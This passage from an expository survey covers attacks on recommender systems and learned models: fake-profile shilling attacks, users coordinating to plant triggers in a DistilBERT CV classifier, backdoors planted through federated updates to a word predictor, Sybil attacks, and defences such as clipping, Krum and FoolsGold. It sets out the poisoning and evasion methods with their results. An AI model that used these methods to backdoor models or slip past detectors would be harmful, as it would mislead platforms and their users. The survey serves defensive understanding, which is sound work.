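The attack didn't depend on the circle of similar people being small. When Lam and Riedl enlarged it from 20 to 500, the results hardly changed, and the system was slightly easier to manipulate overall. A fake profile whose ratings are close to each film's average probably resembles many people moderately well, so it can still get into a larger circle. Lam and Riedl used a single dataset and didn't vary the number of honest users while holding the number of fake ones constant, so their experiments don't show how the attack would scale to a site with millions of users.

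Mobasher and colleagues reported that the average attack worked just as well against user-based methods when the fake profiles rated only a small subset of items, so attackers don't need to know every item's average. The bandwagon attack did nearly as well without any data from the site. It gives top marks to current bestsellers, which so many people have rated that a fake profile has a good chance of matching any given customer.

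### Why comparing items helped, and the attack that got past it

An item-based method finds items similar to film X and predicts Alice's rating of X from her own ratings of those items. If she rated the three most similar films 2, 3 and 2, the prediction will be around 2.3. An attacker can't change Alice's ratings, so fake profiles can only change which films the system regards as similar to X, and they add only a few ratings to each film, most of whose ratings come from honest users. Random and average profiles change these similarities without any direction, since they don't tie film X to particular films that Alice likes.

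Lam and Riedl therefore recommended item-based methods. In their tests, even the strongest attempt to promote the 22 films put, on average, fewer than one of them in each user's top 40. But with this approach, random profiles meant to demote the films made them appear more often, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

Mobasher and colleagues then designed the segment attack for this method. The attacker picks a group of customers, such as horror fans, and creates fake profiles that give the maximum rating to film X and a few horror classics, and the minimum to everything else. Because the same profiles rate X and classics such as *Psycho* highly, the system treats these films as similar. If Alice gave the horror classics 5, 5 and 4, the system's prediction of her rating for X rises to about 4.7. The attacker needs no ratings data, only a list of well-known horror films, and reaches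 the customers who are most likely to buy.

The group tested the attack on a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 100,000 ratings by 943 users, and defined horror fans as people who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of five films, including *Jaws* and *The Shining*. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, a later paper by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues from the same group, reports that fake profiles equal to 1% of the users, about ten accounts, raised an item-based recommender's predicted ratings for horror fans by 0.6 points, enough to lift an average film from 3.6 stars to 4.2. The effect across all users was unremarkable, so an operator who watched only the overall figures might miss the attack.

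The group's longer study, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), concluded that user-based and item-based methods are both highly vulnerable to specific attacks. It found that hybrid systems, which combine several kinds of recommendation, may be more robust. For instance, a system that also uses product descriptions has some information that fake ratings don't change.

Other designs avoid using individual profiles directly. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues tried a method that sorts users into overlapping groups and predicts from each group's combined tastes. Under the segment attack, the rise in predictions levelled off once the fake profiles passed about 5% of the users, while with the item-based method it kept growing slowly. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found through theory and experiment that common nearest-neighbour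 methods, such as the one in Alice's example, are highly susceptible to manipulation, while a class of linear methods is relatively robust. The extra weight of a fake profile thus seems to come largely from the rule for combining ratings, which an operator can change.

### Detecting fakes, and learning to write better ones

Another approach is to find the fake profiles and remove them. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of real profiles and segment attacks. One of its inputs was

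$$\text{WDA}_u = \sum_{i} \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar r_i|}{N_i}$$

where $r_{u,i}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the item's average and $N_i$ is its number of ratings. Disagreeing with the average counts for more when few people have rated the item. Five stars for an item that averages 2.5 add 0.25 if it has 10 ratings, and 0.0025 if it has 1,000. This suits the problem, because little-known items are attractive targets, but it also raises the score of an honest person with a taste for obscure films.

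The researchers hoped to force attackers to choose between strongly biased profiles, which would be easy to recognise, and realistic ones, which would each have less effect and so be needed in conspicuously large numbers. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) looks for an attack's effect on the target item as well as for the fake profiles. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists. A burst of false ratings shifts the target item's numbers, and the method looks for such shifts without needing labelled examples of earlier attacks.

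Attackers can also use machine learning to create fake profiles. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents AUSH, a method that starts from real profiles. It keeps a sample of a real user's ratings and uses a neural network to generate ratings for a few selected items. A second network classifies profiles as genuine or fake, and the two train against each other until the fakes are hard to recognise. The attacker adds the top rating for the target item.

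Lin and colleagues added 50 AUSH profiles to the dataset of 943 users, an increase of about 5%. Each profile rated 94 films instead of the whole catalogue. Against one matrix factorisation method, they raised the targets by 1.75 points, no better than the 1.78 points from the older average attack. Against one neural network, they put the target in the top ten for 20% of users, compared with 2% for the average attack. On Amazon ratings of car products, which are much sparser, AUSH got the target into fewer than 1% of lists from the same network, compared with 22% for the simple segment attack.

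The clearer gain was in concealment. A detector that caught most of the older fakes struggled to catch the generated ones, whose ratings were less than a quarter as far from the real distribution as those of the average attack. The team called the generated profiles "virtually undetectable", which is too strong as a general claim because they used one main detector on one dataset. The method also requires real people's ratings to copy, which only some sites publish. Still, the results weaken the hope that realistic fake profiles must have little influence.

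Attackers also use language models to write convincing fake reviews, according to Data Skeptic's podcast page *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*. These reviews would matter for a recommender that uses review text as well as star ratings, but the effect is hard to estimate because companies rarely publish data on attacks. Detecting fake accounts doesn't help when the accounts are genuine, as when real listeners agree to add the same song to their playlists.

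### Influence that a rater has to earn

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the influence limiter, which they introduced in 2007. It doesn't require anyone to decide which profiles are fake. A new account starts with almost no influence and gains more as its ratings prove useful.

Each time someone rates a film, the system records how far that rating moved its prediction for Alice. If Alice later rates the film herself, the system can check whether the earlier rating brought the prediction closer to her real opinion. The account that gave the earlier rating gains credit if it made the prediction more accurate and loses credit if it made it less accurate. An account that repeats ratings others have already given gains little credit, because those ratings have already moved the prediction.

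The system then scales down each account's next rating so that, over all the items it rates,

$$\text{total harm} \le \text{total help} + \frac{c}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and $c$ is the total damage the operator is willing to accept. If $n$ is 1,000 and $c$ is 10 units of prediction error, each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. An attacker can increase this allowance with honest ratings and then use it for a false one, but must first improve the predictions by almost as much as they later worsen them. Even with all 1,000 accounts, the net damage can't exceed 10 units.

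The guarantee holds for any number or percentage of honest raters, but it assumes a limit on the number of fake accounts. With a plain average, a small site is much easier to manipulate than a large one.

The limiter can't distinguish a knowledgeable newcomer from a fake account that has made a few good guesses, so it also has to ignore part of what honest newcomers contribute. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each genuine rater is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$. With $c = 1$, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 doubles this limit. The limit grows slowly as the number of fake accounts rises, but it never stops growing. They also proved that any system with the same guarantee must lose about this much information in the worst case. If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, a system is safe only if it ignores everyone's ratings.

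The bound applies separately to each person who receives recommendations (or each group that receives identical ones), so an attacker could do up to $c$ units of damage to each. It also covers only the immediate change in a prediction. A false rating that does little harm at first might distort how the system handles later ratings, a problem Resnick and Sami leave open. The method also needs feedback, because nobody earns credit for a prediction that Alice never checks.

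### Fraud on real platforms

Sellers and pranksters interfere with recommendations, though the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. In 2002, Amazon began recommending a sex manual for gay men to people who looked at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide. Van Roy and Yan cite this as manipulation but note that the motive may not have been commercial. Resnick and Sami mention a side market for votes on Digg, a site that recommended articles. In both cases, we know that somebody tried to manipulate the recommendations, but not how many accounts it took. Lam and Riedl found no signs of shilling on MovieLens when they searched for it after a regular user became convinced that people were promoting new films.

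Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, measured the effect of real spam instead of simulated profiles. They used Amazon reviews of beauty and health products and Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants. They classed Yelp users as spammers if the site's filter had caught at least one of their reviews, and Amazon users if they had written a favourable review that other customers mostly found unhelpful. They compared a matrix factorisation system's predictions with and without these users' reviews.

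| Reviews | Spammers among users | Average shift in predictions | Genuine users with worse recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, beauty | 3.3% | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| Amazon, health | 4.1% | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| Yelp, hotels | 14.9% | 0.15 | 4.0% |
| Yelp, restaurants | 20.3% | 0.13 | 26.6% |

Simulated attacks in earlier studies shifted predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Shrestha and colleagues found much smaller shifts, which they argue are not enough to promote or demote a product. The spammers made up a larger share of users than most simulated attackers do, so a lack of coordination is a likelier explanation than a lack of spammers. Spammers who promote different businesses don't all push one item, and few had reason to imitate other customers' tastes. The datasets also average fewer than two ratings per user, which leaves little of a profile to imitate.

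The labels are imperfect too. An unhelpful shampoo review may be sincere, and the Yelp reviews were only those the filter had already caught, so the count would leave out more skilful fakes. The results therefore suggest that ordinary, uncoordinated spam does less damage than the simulations imply, but they provide little evidence about a planned attack on one product. The averages also understate the harm to some users. Among the restaurant reviews, more than a quarter of genuine users got worse recommendations, and those most affected included people whose tastes differed from the majority's. A stricter filter might wrongly flag the same people as spammers.

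## Users who organise to change what a model learns

In algorithmic collective action, users of a platform coordinate changes to their own data so that the platform's model treats them better. For example, fans of a little-known musician can change a music recommender by agreeing to add the same song to their playlists, without opening any fake accounts. Freelancers whom software ranks for jobs might also organise in this way. On a large platform, users have to act together because one person's data are too small a part of the total to have much effect. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) develops a mathematical theory of such groups.

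### Outnumbering the honest users of a signal

In Hardt's model, a fraction $\alpha$ of the users join the group and change their data by an agreed rule. Everyone else behaves as before, and the firm trains a classifier on the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

where $P^*$ is the distribution of the members' changed data and $P_0$ is the distribution of ordinary data. The simplest rule is to plant a signal. Each member adds an inconspicuous mark, such as an odd formatting symbol in a CV, and changes the CV's label to the one the group wants, such as "web developer". The group succeeds if the classifier then gives that label to any CV with the mark. Technically, this is a backdoor with the mark as its trigger.

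Let $S(\alpha)$ be the share of ordinary CVs that get the desired label once someone adds the mark to them. Hardt and colleagues proved that

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta+\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\cdot\xi$$

This is the corrected version from 2024, after another researcher, Etienne Gauthier, found a mistake in the original analysis. It has three other quantities:

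- $\xi$ (xi) is the rarity of the signal, the largest share of ordinary data that already contains it.
- $\Delta$ measures how unlikely the desired label is in ordinary data with the signal. It is the gap between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the desired one, in the worst case for the group.
- $\epsilon$ measures how far the firm's classifier is from ideal. The classifier chooses labels as an ideal one would if the label probabilities were off by at most $\epsilon$, which has to be below 0.5.

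Suppose 5,000 of a million freelancers join, so $\alpha$ is 0.005. Suppose also that one ordinary CV in 10,000 already has the symbol, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and $\Delta$ has its maximum value of 1. The middle fraction is then 1.25, and the group's success is at least $1 - 199 \times 1.25 \times 0.0001$, or 97.5%. If one ordinary CV in 100 had the symbol, the formula would give a number below zero, so it would not guarantee any success.

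The table shows how many of the million freelancers are enough to guarantee 90% success, with the same $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$.

| Ordinary CVs with the signal | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 111,000 (11.1%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,300 (1.2%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,250 (0.12%) |

Rarity matters so much because the classifier learns what the signal predicts from the data that contain it. If $n$ members and $m$ other people use the signal, the term $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$ equals $m/n$, because the total number of users cancels out. In this example, the group therefore needs 12.5 members for every outsider who uses the signal, however many users the platform has.

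This is a formal reason why honest data can't dilute an invented trigger, since $m$ stays at zero however large the platform becomes. If the signal is a common phrase, $m$ grows with the number of users, so the group needs a share of the total. The bound fits the 250-document result but doesn't predict the number. With $m$ at zero, it implies that a single member could succeed. That is because it assumes that the firm knows the data distribution perfectly and has a close to ideal classifier, whereas a real model needs more than one example to learn a pattern.

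A group may instead want the model to ignore something, such as the length of a video when it decides which videos to promote. Other people's data then bear directly on the question, and the group needs a larger share. In Hardt's theory, the group size that guarantees success depends on $\tau$ (tau), which measures how much the hidden information changes the label probabilities on average. For an ideal classifier and a success rate of $S^*$, a sufficient share is

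$$\alpha = \frac{2\tau}{1-S^*+2\tau}$$

If knowing the length changes the probabilities by five percentage points on average, the formula gives a group size of 50% of all users for 90% success. A smaller group might also succeed, since the formula gives only a size that is certain to be enough.

### A formatting symbol in 125 CVs

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 CVs from a platform for freelancers. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of the CVs to recognise ten skills in software and IT. The group's signal was a small dash that no other CV used, which members inserted after every 20 words. The researchers then put the dash in the remaining CVs and counted how often the model assigned the group's chosen skill.

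When members could change both the text and the label, the group reliably controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs. But a freelancer may be unable to change the label. In a second version, only people who already had the chosen skill as a label added the dash, so every label stayed true. Once about 10% of these people took part (1% to 5% of all the CVs, depending on how common the skill was), the model included the skill among its predictions but did not consistently rank it first.

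The group had more trouble in the second version because the rest of a CV often pointed clearly to another skill. When the team replaced some of the labels with random ones, this competing evidence became weaker and the group needed fewer members. Longer training also helped the group, but the spacing of the dashes made little difference. All the tests used the same dataset at the same size, so they do not show whether 125 CVs would be enough among a million.

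The bound contains quantities that group members can't observe, such as how other people's data are distributed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, showed how members can pool their data to estimate their chances before they take any risk. The error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so quadrupling the membership halves it. The researchers conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, because 1% of a large platform is more people than 1% of a small one and can plan better. They don't claim that the same number of people would be enough on both.

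### Sixty playlists and one song

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. Each fan adds the song to one playlist they already own and changes nothing else. They simulated this with a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers, trained on a million public Spotify playlists. The model learns which songs tend to follow which others, so where each fan places the new song matters.

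One strategy is for fans to put the new song directly after the least popular song in each playlist. Almost half the songs in the dataset appear only once, so the model may have no other evidence about what should follow them. A single fan's choice can then outweigh everything else the model has learned about that point in a playlist. The freelancers got the same advantage from a symbol nobody else used.

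The researchers measured amplification, which is the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of playlists that the fans changed. An amplification of 1 means the song is as common in the recommendations as in the training data. The last column is the amplification multiplied by the group's share.

| Playlists changed | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the least popular song | Playlists that get the song, second method |
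|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Putting the song at the same early position in every playlist achieved almost nothing. Baumann and Mendler-Dünne​r report an amplification of up to 25 for groups with as few as 60 playlists, but their detailed results give that figure for about 250 playlists. They also found that the song could get up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often. The gains are large relative to the effort but small in absolute terms. Even at an amplification of 25, 60 playlists would get the song recommended for only 0.15% of other playlists.

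Larger groups did better with another strategy, placing the song just before one that was popular among the members. With 2% of all playlists, the amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the song for about a fifth of other playlists. Members can find popular songs from their own playlists, but they need data on everyone's playlists to find the least popular songs. The researchers instead used public counts of how often people had streamed each song. For a group with 1% of the playlists, using these counts achieved more than 85% of the amplification possible with full information.

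Every recommendation of the new song takes a place from another song. The losses fell on songs of all levels of popularity, and no single artist lost much. Even when the group had more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations replaced a song the listener would have wanted. The members' own recommendations were about as good as before. The simulation covers only one song and one group, though, and the losses could add up if thousands of fan groups did the same.

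### Whether people would join

A group that succeeds can earn its members money. *Performative Prediction* (2023) considers a platform that promotes an offering whenever its classifier gives the offering a favourable label. If promotion adds $\beta$ to a seller's revenue and the signal itself doesn't put customers off, members gain at least $S(\alpha)\,\beta$ on average, where $S(\alpha)$ is the group's success rate. With a 97.5% success rate and a promotion worth $200 a month, each member would gain at least $195 a month on average.

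But people may prefer to benefit without taking part. In Hardt's simple economic model, joining costs $c$, and people who stay out still get a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit. Joining makes sense only if

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the full benefit is worth 1 and the burden of joining is 0.1. If outsiders get half the benefit, people have a reason to join once the success rate exceeds 20%. If outsiders get 90% of it, nobody has a reason to join even if success is certain. The CV symbol has this problem, since anyone who hears about it can add it to a CV later without having helped to train the model. A group could keep the symbol secret, but that would make recruitment harder.

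### Rival groups and firms that respond

Several groups may try to influence the same model, perhaps without knowing about each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CV experiment with two groups that used different symbols and wanted different labels. In one test, each group had nearly 100% success alone, but success fell to as low as about 25% when both took part.

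The groups interfered with each other because the software that splits text into tokens treated their two symbols as identical, which neither group would have been likely to foresee. Both symbols were absent from the ordinary CVs, but the model received them as one signal with two contradictory labels. One group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. When the groups used two symbols that the software could distinguish, and that appeared fewer than 30 times in the ordinary data, they didn't interfere with each other and sometimes even helped each other. A signal therefore has to be rare in the form the model receives, which users of a commercial product may be unable to check.

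Karan's team also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people on a film recommender. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other slightly, as did two groups that demoted different films. A group that promoted films and one that demoted other films interfered with each other, even when their members had very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

A firm can also make its model less responsive to small groups. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) studies differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a trained model, partly by adding random noise during training. In tests on CVs, two sets of images and bank marketing data, a group needed more members to achieve near-perfect success when privacy was stronger. Stronger privacy also made the firm's model less accurate, so a firm couldn't use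 it to block large groups without harming its own product.

Solanki and colleagues warn that firms could use privacy as a pretext for weakening collective action, but they found no specific evidence that any firm has done so. Members may also want some privacy, because a model that reveals more about its training data could expose who took part. A simpler response to the CV group would be to delete unusual symbols before training, though this wouldn't stop fans who add an ordinary song to an ordinary playlist.

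These experiments used classifiers and recommenders. Karan's team expects larger language models to show similarly strong interactions between groups, but did not test any.

### Telling a campaign from an attack

Supporters of collective action argue that users often have no other way to influence these systems. Software determines which jobs gig workers see and how those workers are ranked, and one worker can rarely change it alone. The Deezer model's recommendations gave 10% of artists 80% of the places, which leaves little room for newcomers. Collective action could also help a minority whose needs barely show up in the data. Hardt and colleagues mention a group that acts on behalf of a vulnerable part of the population rather than for its own benefit.

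Such a group need not harm the platform. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses users who deliberately interact with an item that a recommender would otherwise suppress. It identifies conditions under which this improves recommendations for some people without making them worse for anyone, and also benefits the platform by common measures of its interests. The result is theoretical, so it shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are.

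Hardt's bound gives the same guarantee to anyone who controls a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, whether 5,000 freelancers or one attacker with 5,000 accounts. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the users are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the firm's. Karan and colleagues object that the usual terms "attacker" and "defender" assume the system deserves defending. They don't claim that all collective action is beneficial, and they want platforms to be more transparent so that people can recognise harmful uses of it.

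Researchers often distinguish collective action from an attack by whether the participants are real people using their own data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast the fans in their study with the fraudulent profiles used in shilling attacks, and allow each fan only one small change to a playlist that people actually listen to. But they acknowledge that one person with many playlists could use the same method for private gain, and one person could easily manage 60 playlists. Popular artists could also use it to become even more dominant. A campaign without fake profiles can therefore still be unfair.

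Harm to others is a better test, and the two main experiments differ on it. The playlist study measured the effect on other artists and listeners and found little damage. The CV study counted a success whenever the symbol produced the chosen skill, whether or not the applicant had it. On a real platform, this could mislead employers and push qualified people who didn't know about the symbol further down the list. The risk remains even in the version where every member's label was true, because the false claims appear only when other people use the symbol later.

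Disclosure is harder to use as a test. Hardt's examples of signals include watermarks that viewers can't see, and the firm could easily remove a signal that a group had published. A group could be open about its aims and membership while keeping the signal secret, as a union might announce a dispute without revealing its tactics. The firm would then know whom to negotiate with, but it couldn't tell from the training data alone whether the signal came from that group or an imitator.

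## Fake participants in distributed training

In federated learning, participants do part of the training on their own devices and send in changes to the model's weights, whereas fans who edit their playlists change only the training data. Google uses this method for next-word suggestions in its phone keyboard, Gboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). Messages and recordings don't have to leave the phone, which protects privacy but also prevents the company from inspecting the data behind a change.

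### How many devices train one model

Training happens in rounds:

1. The server picks a random group of devices, typically a few hundred out of millions, and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains its copy for a short time on its owner's data.
3. The device subtracts the old weights from the new ones and sends the difference, called an update, to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the current model and starts the next round.

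If $m$ devices take part and device $i$ sends the update $u_i$, the weights change from $w_t$ to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

Unlike a film rating, an update has no maximum size. Suppose 999 honest devices each send an update of +0.01 for some weight, and an attacker wants to lower that weight by 0.5. Sending −0.5 has almost no effect, since the average is still about +0.0095. Sending −500, which is 1,000 times as much, brings the average to −0.49. The attacker can do this for every weight at once and move the model as far as they like.

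Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that giving participants different weights in the average doesn't stop a dishonest participant from controlling it, unless that participant's weight is zero. If the attacker's weight is $\lambda$ and the other participants' weighted updates add up to $S$, the attacker can force any result $U$ by sending $(U - S)/\lambda$. In the example this is −509.99, which brings the average to exactly −0.5. Exact control requires knowing what everyone else sends, but late in training the honest updates mostly cancel out, so an attacker can ignore them.

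### A backdoor from eight participants

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used this weakness to plant backdoors. Their attacker trains a copy of the model that works normally except for the backdoor, then enlarges the update so that averaging it with other participants' updates doesn't cancel it out. This in effect replaces the shared model with the attacker's copy.

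One test used a word predictor trained on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 of them taking part in each round. The backdoor made the model complete a chosen sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", with the word "delicious". A single enlarged update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without making the model's ordinary predictions worse. When the attacker controlled eight of the 80,000 participants (0.01%), the success rate averaged 50% over 100 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned the data on their devices needed far more participants. The paper puts the number at 400 in its introduction but at 2.5%, or about 2,000, in its results.

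One malicious participant is enough to insert a backdoor once the server picks it, but the attacker's share of all participants determines how often that happens. If the attacker controls eight of 80,000 devices and the server picks 100 per round, it picks one of the attacker's about once in 100 rounds. With eight among ten million, that would happen about once in 12,500 rounds, and honest training might erase the backdoor in between.

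Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, but those planted in a nearly finished model lasted much longer. Backdoors attached to common phrases also faded faster than those attached to unusual ones, probably because honest users' data overwrote them. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice, because it assumes a more powerful attacker than ordinary data poisoning does.

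### Limiting the size of an update

The obvious defence is clipping, which scales down any update larger than a set limit. If $\lVert u \rVert$ is the length of an update (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and $M$ is the limit, the server uses

$$\frac{u}{\max(1,\ \lVert u \rVert / M)}$$

One device among 1,000 can then move the average by at most $M/1000$, whatever it sends.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested limits on the length of each update (clipping) using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The backdoor made the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of users, a limit of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not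 stop it, although adding a little random noise helped. Even without clipping, the attack weakened when attackers made up less than 1% of users.

The attackers faced different honest data in the two studies, which can explain why this result seems to conflict with the eight participants in the Reddit test. Sun's team gave honest users correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, so those users' updates kept correcting the model. Many of Bagdasaryan's backdoors used rare sentences, and in the image tests only the attacker had pictures with the trigger. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied to Sun's team by aiming backdoors at inputs that are rare in honest data.

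Clipping also worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and got a backdoor success rate of about 88% without a defence and 16% with clipping and a little noise. On Reddit comments, clipping alone left three backdoors with success rates of 60% to 70%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor could survive clipping if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Clipping limits low enough to stop the backdoor made the model noticeably worse for everyone.

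Clipping is harder to enforce in federated systems that use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Each device then has to prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that doing this efficiently was an open problem.

### Why one party can pose as many

Limiting each participant's influence gives an attacker a reason to pose as many participants. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur found that members of a network generally cannot prevent this without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. He assumed that every message reaches everyone within a fixed time and that nobody can break the encryption. Real networks are less favorable, which makes his result stronger. He also assumed that members know each other only through messages.

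Without an authority, a member can test newcomers directly or trust identities that others vouch for. A direct test sets a task that one computer can't do for two identities at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved two limits on such tests:

- The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. An attacker with 100 times that member's computing power can pass it as 100 different identities.
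- Members have to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass the test, reuse the same computer for the next identity and continue without limit.

Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs 50 vouchers, an attacker who already has 50 accepted identities can vouch for any number of new ones. If honest members run their tests at different times, an attacker with one computer's worth of power can present a different identity to each group of 50 and get 20 accepted among 1,000 honest members.

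A network without a central authority is safe from fake participants only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all members test all identities simultaneously, and more members must vouch for each newcomer than there are dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. The first fails when some participants use cheap phones and an attacker can rent a data centre.

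An authority that issues identities can, in principle, keep out fake participants. It need not be a formal body, and a phone maker that builds a secret key into each device acts as one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check identities by hand or in person, which is expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen ones.

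### Krum and the honest majority

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which replaces the average with a single update that has close neighbours. If the server receives $n$ updates and at most $f$ are assumed to be dishonest, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total.

Suppose five honest participants propose changing a weight by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and two dishonest ones propose 50. The average is about 15. With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, Krum adds up the squared distances from each proposal to its three nearest neighbours. It picks 1.0, which has the lowest total, 0.09. The total for each 50 is in the thousands.

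It ignores distant updates because two attackers could exploit a server that chose the update closest to all the others. One would send an extreme update to shift the centre of the group, and the other would send an update at the new centre, which the server would then choose.

The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so with 1,000 participants Krum can tolerate up to 498 dishonest ones. If four more fake participants join the example and also propose 50, there are six fakes and five honest participants, and Krum picks 50. An attacker who can freely create identities can exceed the limit of any defence that relies on an honest majority. Recruiting more honest users raises the limit, but the attacker can exceed it again by opening more accounts.

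Krum can fail even with few fakes. Blanchard's proof assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same source, but phone users write about different things in different languages, so their updates are far apart. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can send a backdoored update close to the current model, where Krum is likely to choose it without the attacker having to enlarge it.

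Krum also discards nearly everything that honest users contribute. Shejwalkar and colleagues report 46.9% accuracy with Krum on an image dataset, compared with 86.6% with plain averaging. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%.

### Looking for participants who act alike

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed a defence for cases where fakes may outnumber honest participants. They first measured how many fakes an undefended system could withstand. Ten honest participants each had images of a different handwritten digit, and the fakes had images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one fake, the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and with two it read 96.2% that way. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Only one honest participant had images of 1s, so the two fakes outnumbered the one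 person whose data contradicted theirs.

The defence, FoolsGold, relies on the fact that fakes with a common goal keep pushing the model in the same direction, while honest people's data differ. The server adds up all of participant $i$'s updates so far into a total $H_i$ and compares it with every other participant's total by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(i,j) = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert\,\lVert H_j \rVert}$$

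The similarity is 1 when two totals point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A participant's influence starts at 1 minus their highest similarity to anyone else. Two fakes with a similarity of 0.95 would start at 0.05, and an honest participant whose closest match is 0.2 would start at 0.8. Further steps restore some influence to honest participants who resemble fakes by accident, and set very small values to zero. Without that last step, a large enough group of fakes could still outweigh the honest participants through many tiny contributions.

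FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 fake participants alongside ten honest ones, without requiring the number of fakes as an input. With five fakes, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, even when honest participants had overlapping data. FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's. Combining it with Multi-Krum, configured for one dishonest participant, stopped a lone attacker and a group of fakes at the same time.

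Attackers can try to avoid detection by varying their updates. In one of Fung's tests, two fake participants added random noise that made their updates look different but cancelled out when the updates were added together. FoolsGold could detect them by comparing only the 10% of weights that mattered most to the model's predictions. Comparing only 1% made honest participants look alike too, and the model became less accurate.

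The attack worked better when the fakes monitored their similarity to one another and sent poisoned updates only when it was low. With a very strict threshold of 0.01, this took at least ten fakes for each honest opponent, whereas a system without FoolsGold requires only slightly more fakes than opponents. FoolsGold therefore makes an attack harder but can't rule it out. It also can't work with secure aggregation, because the server has to see each update. And it would probably penalise real people who act together, such as fans who all add the same song to their playlists.

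### How many devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that much of this research assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Earlier studies of attacks meant to lower a model's accuracy let the attacker control 20% to 50% of participants. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The team considers 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who only poisons data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and sends arbitrary updates. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at the team's estimate of about $25 each, not including pay for the engineers who run the attack.

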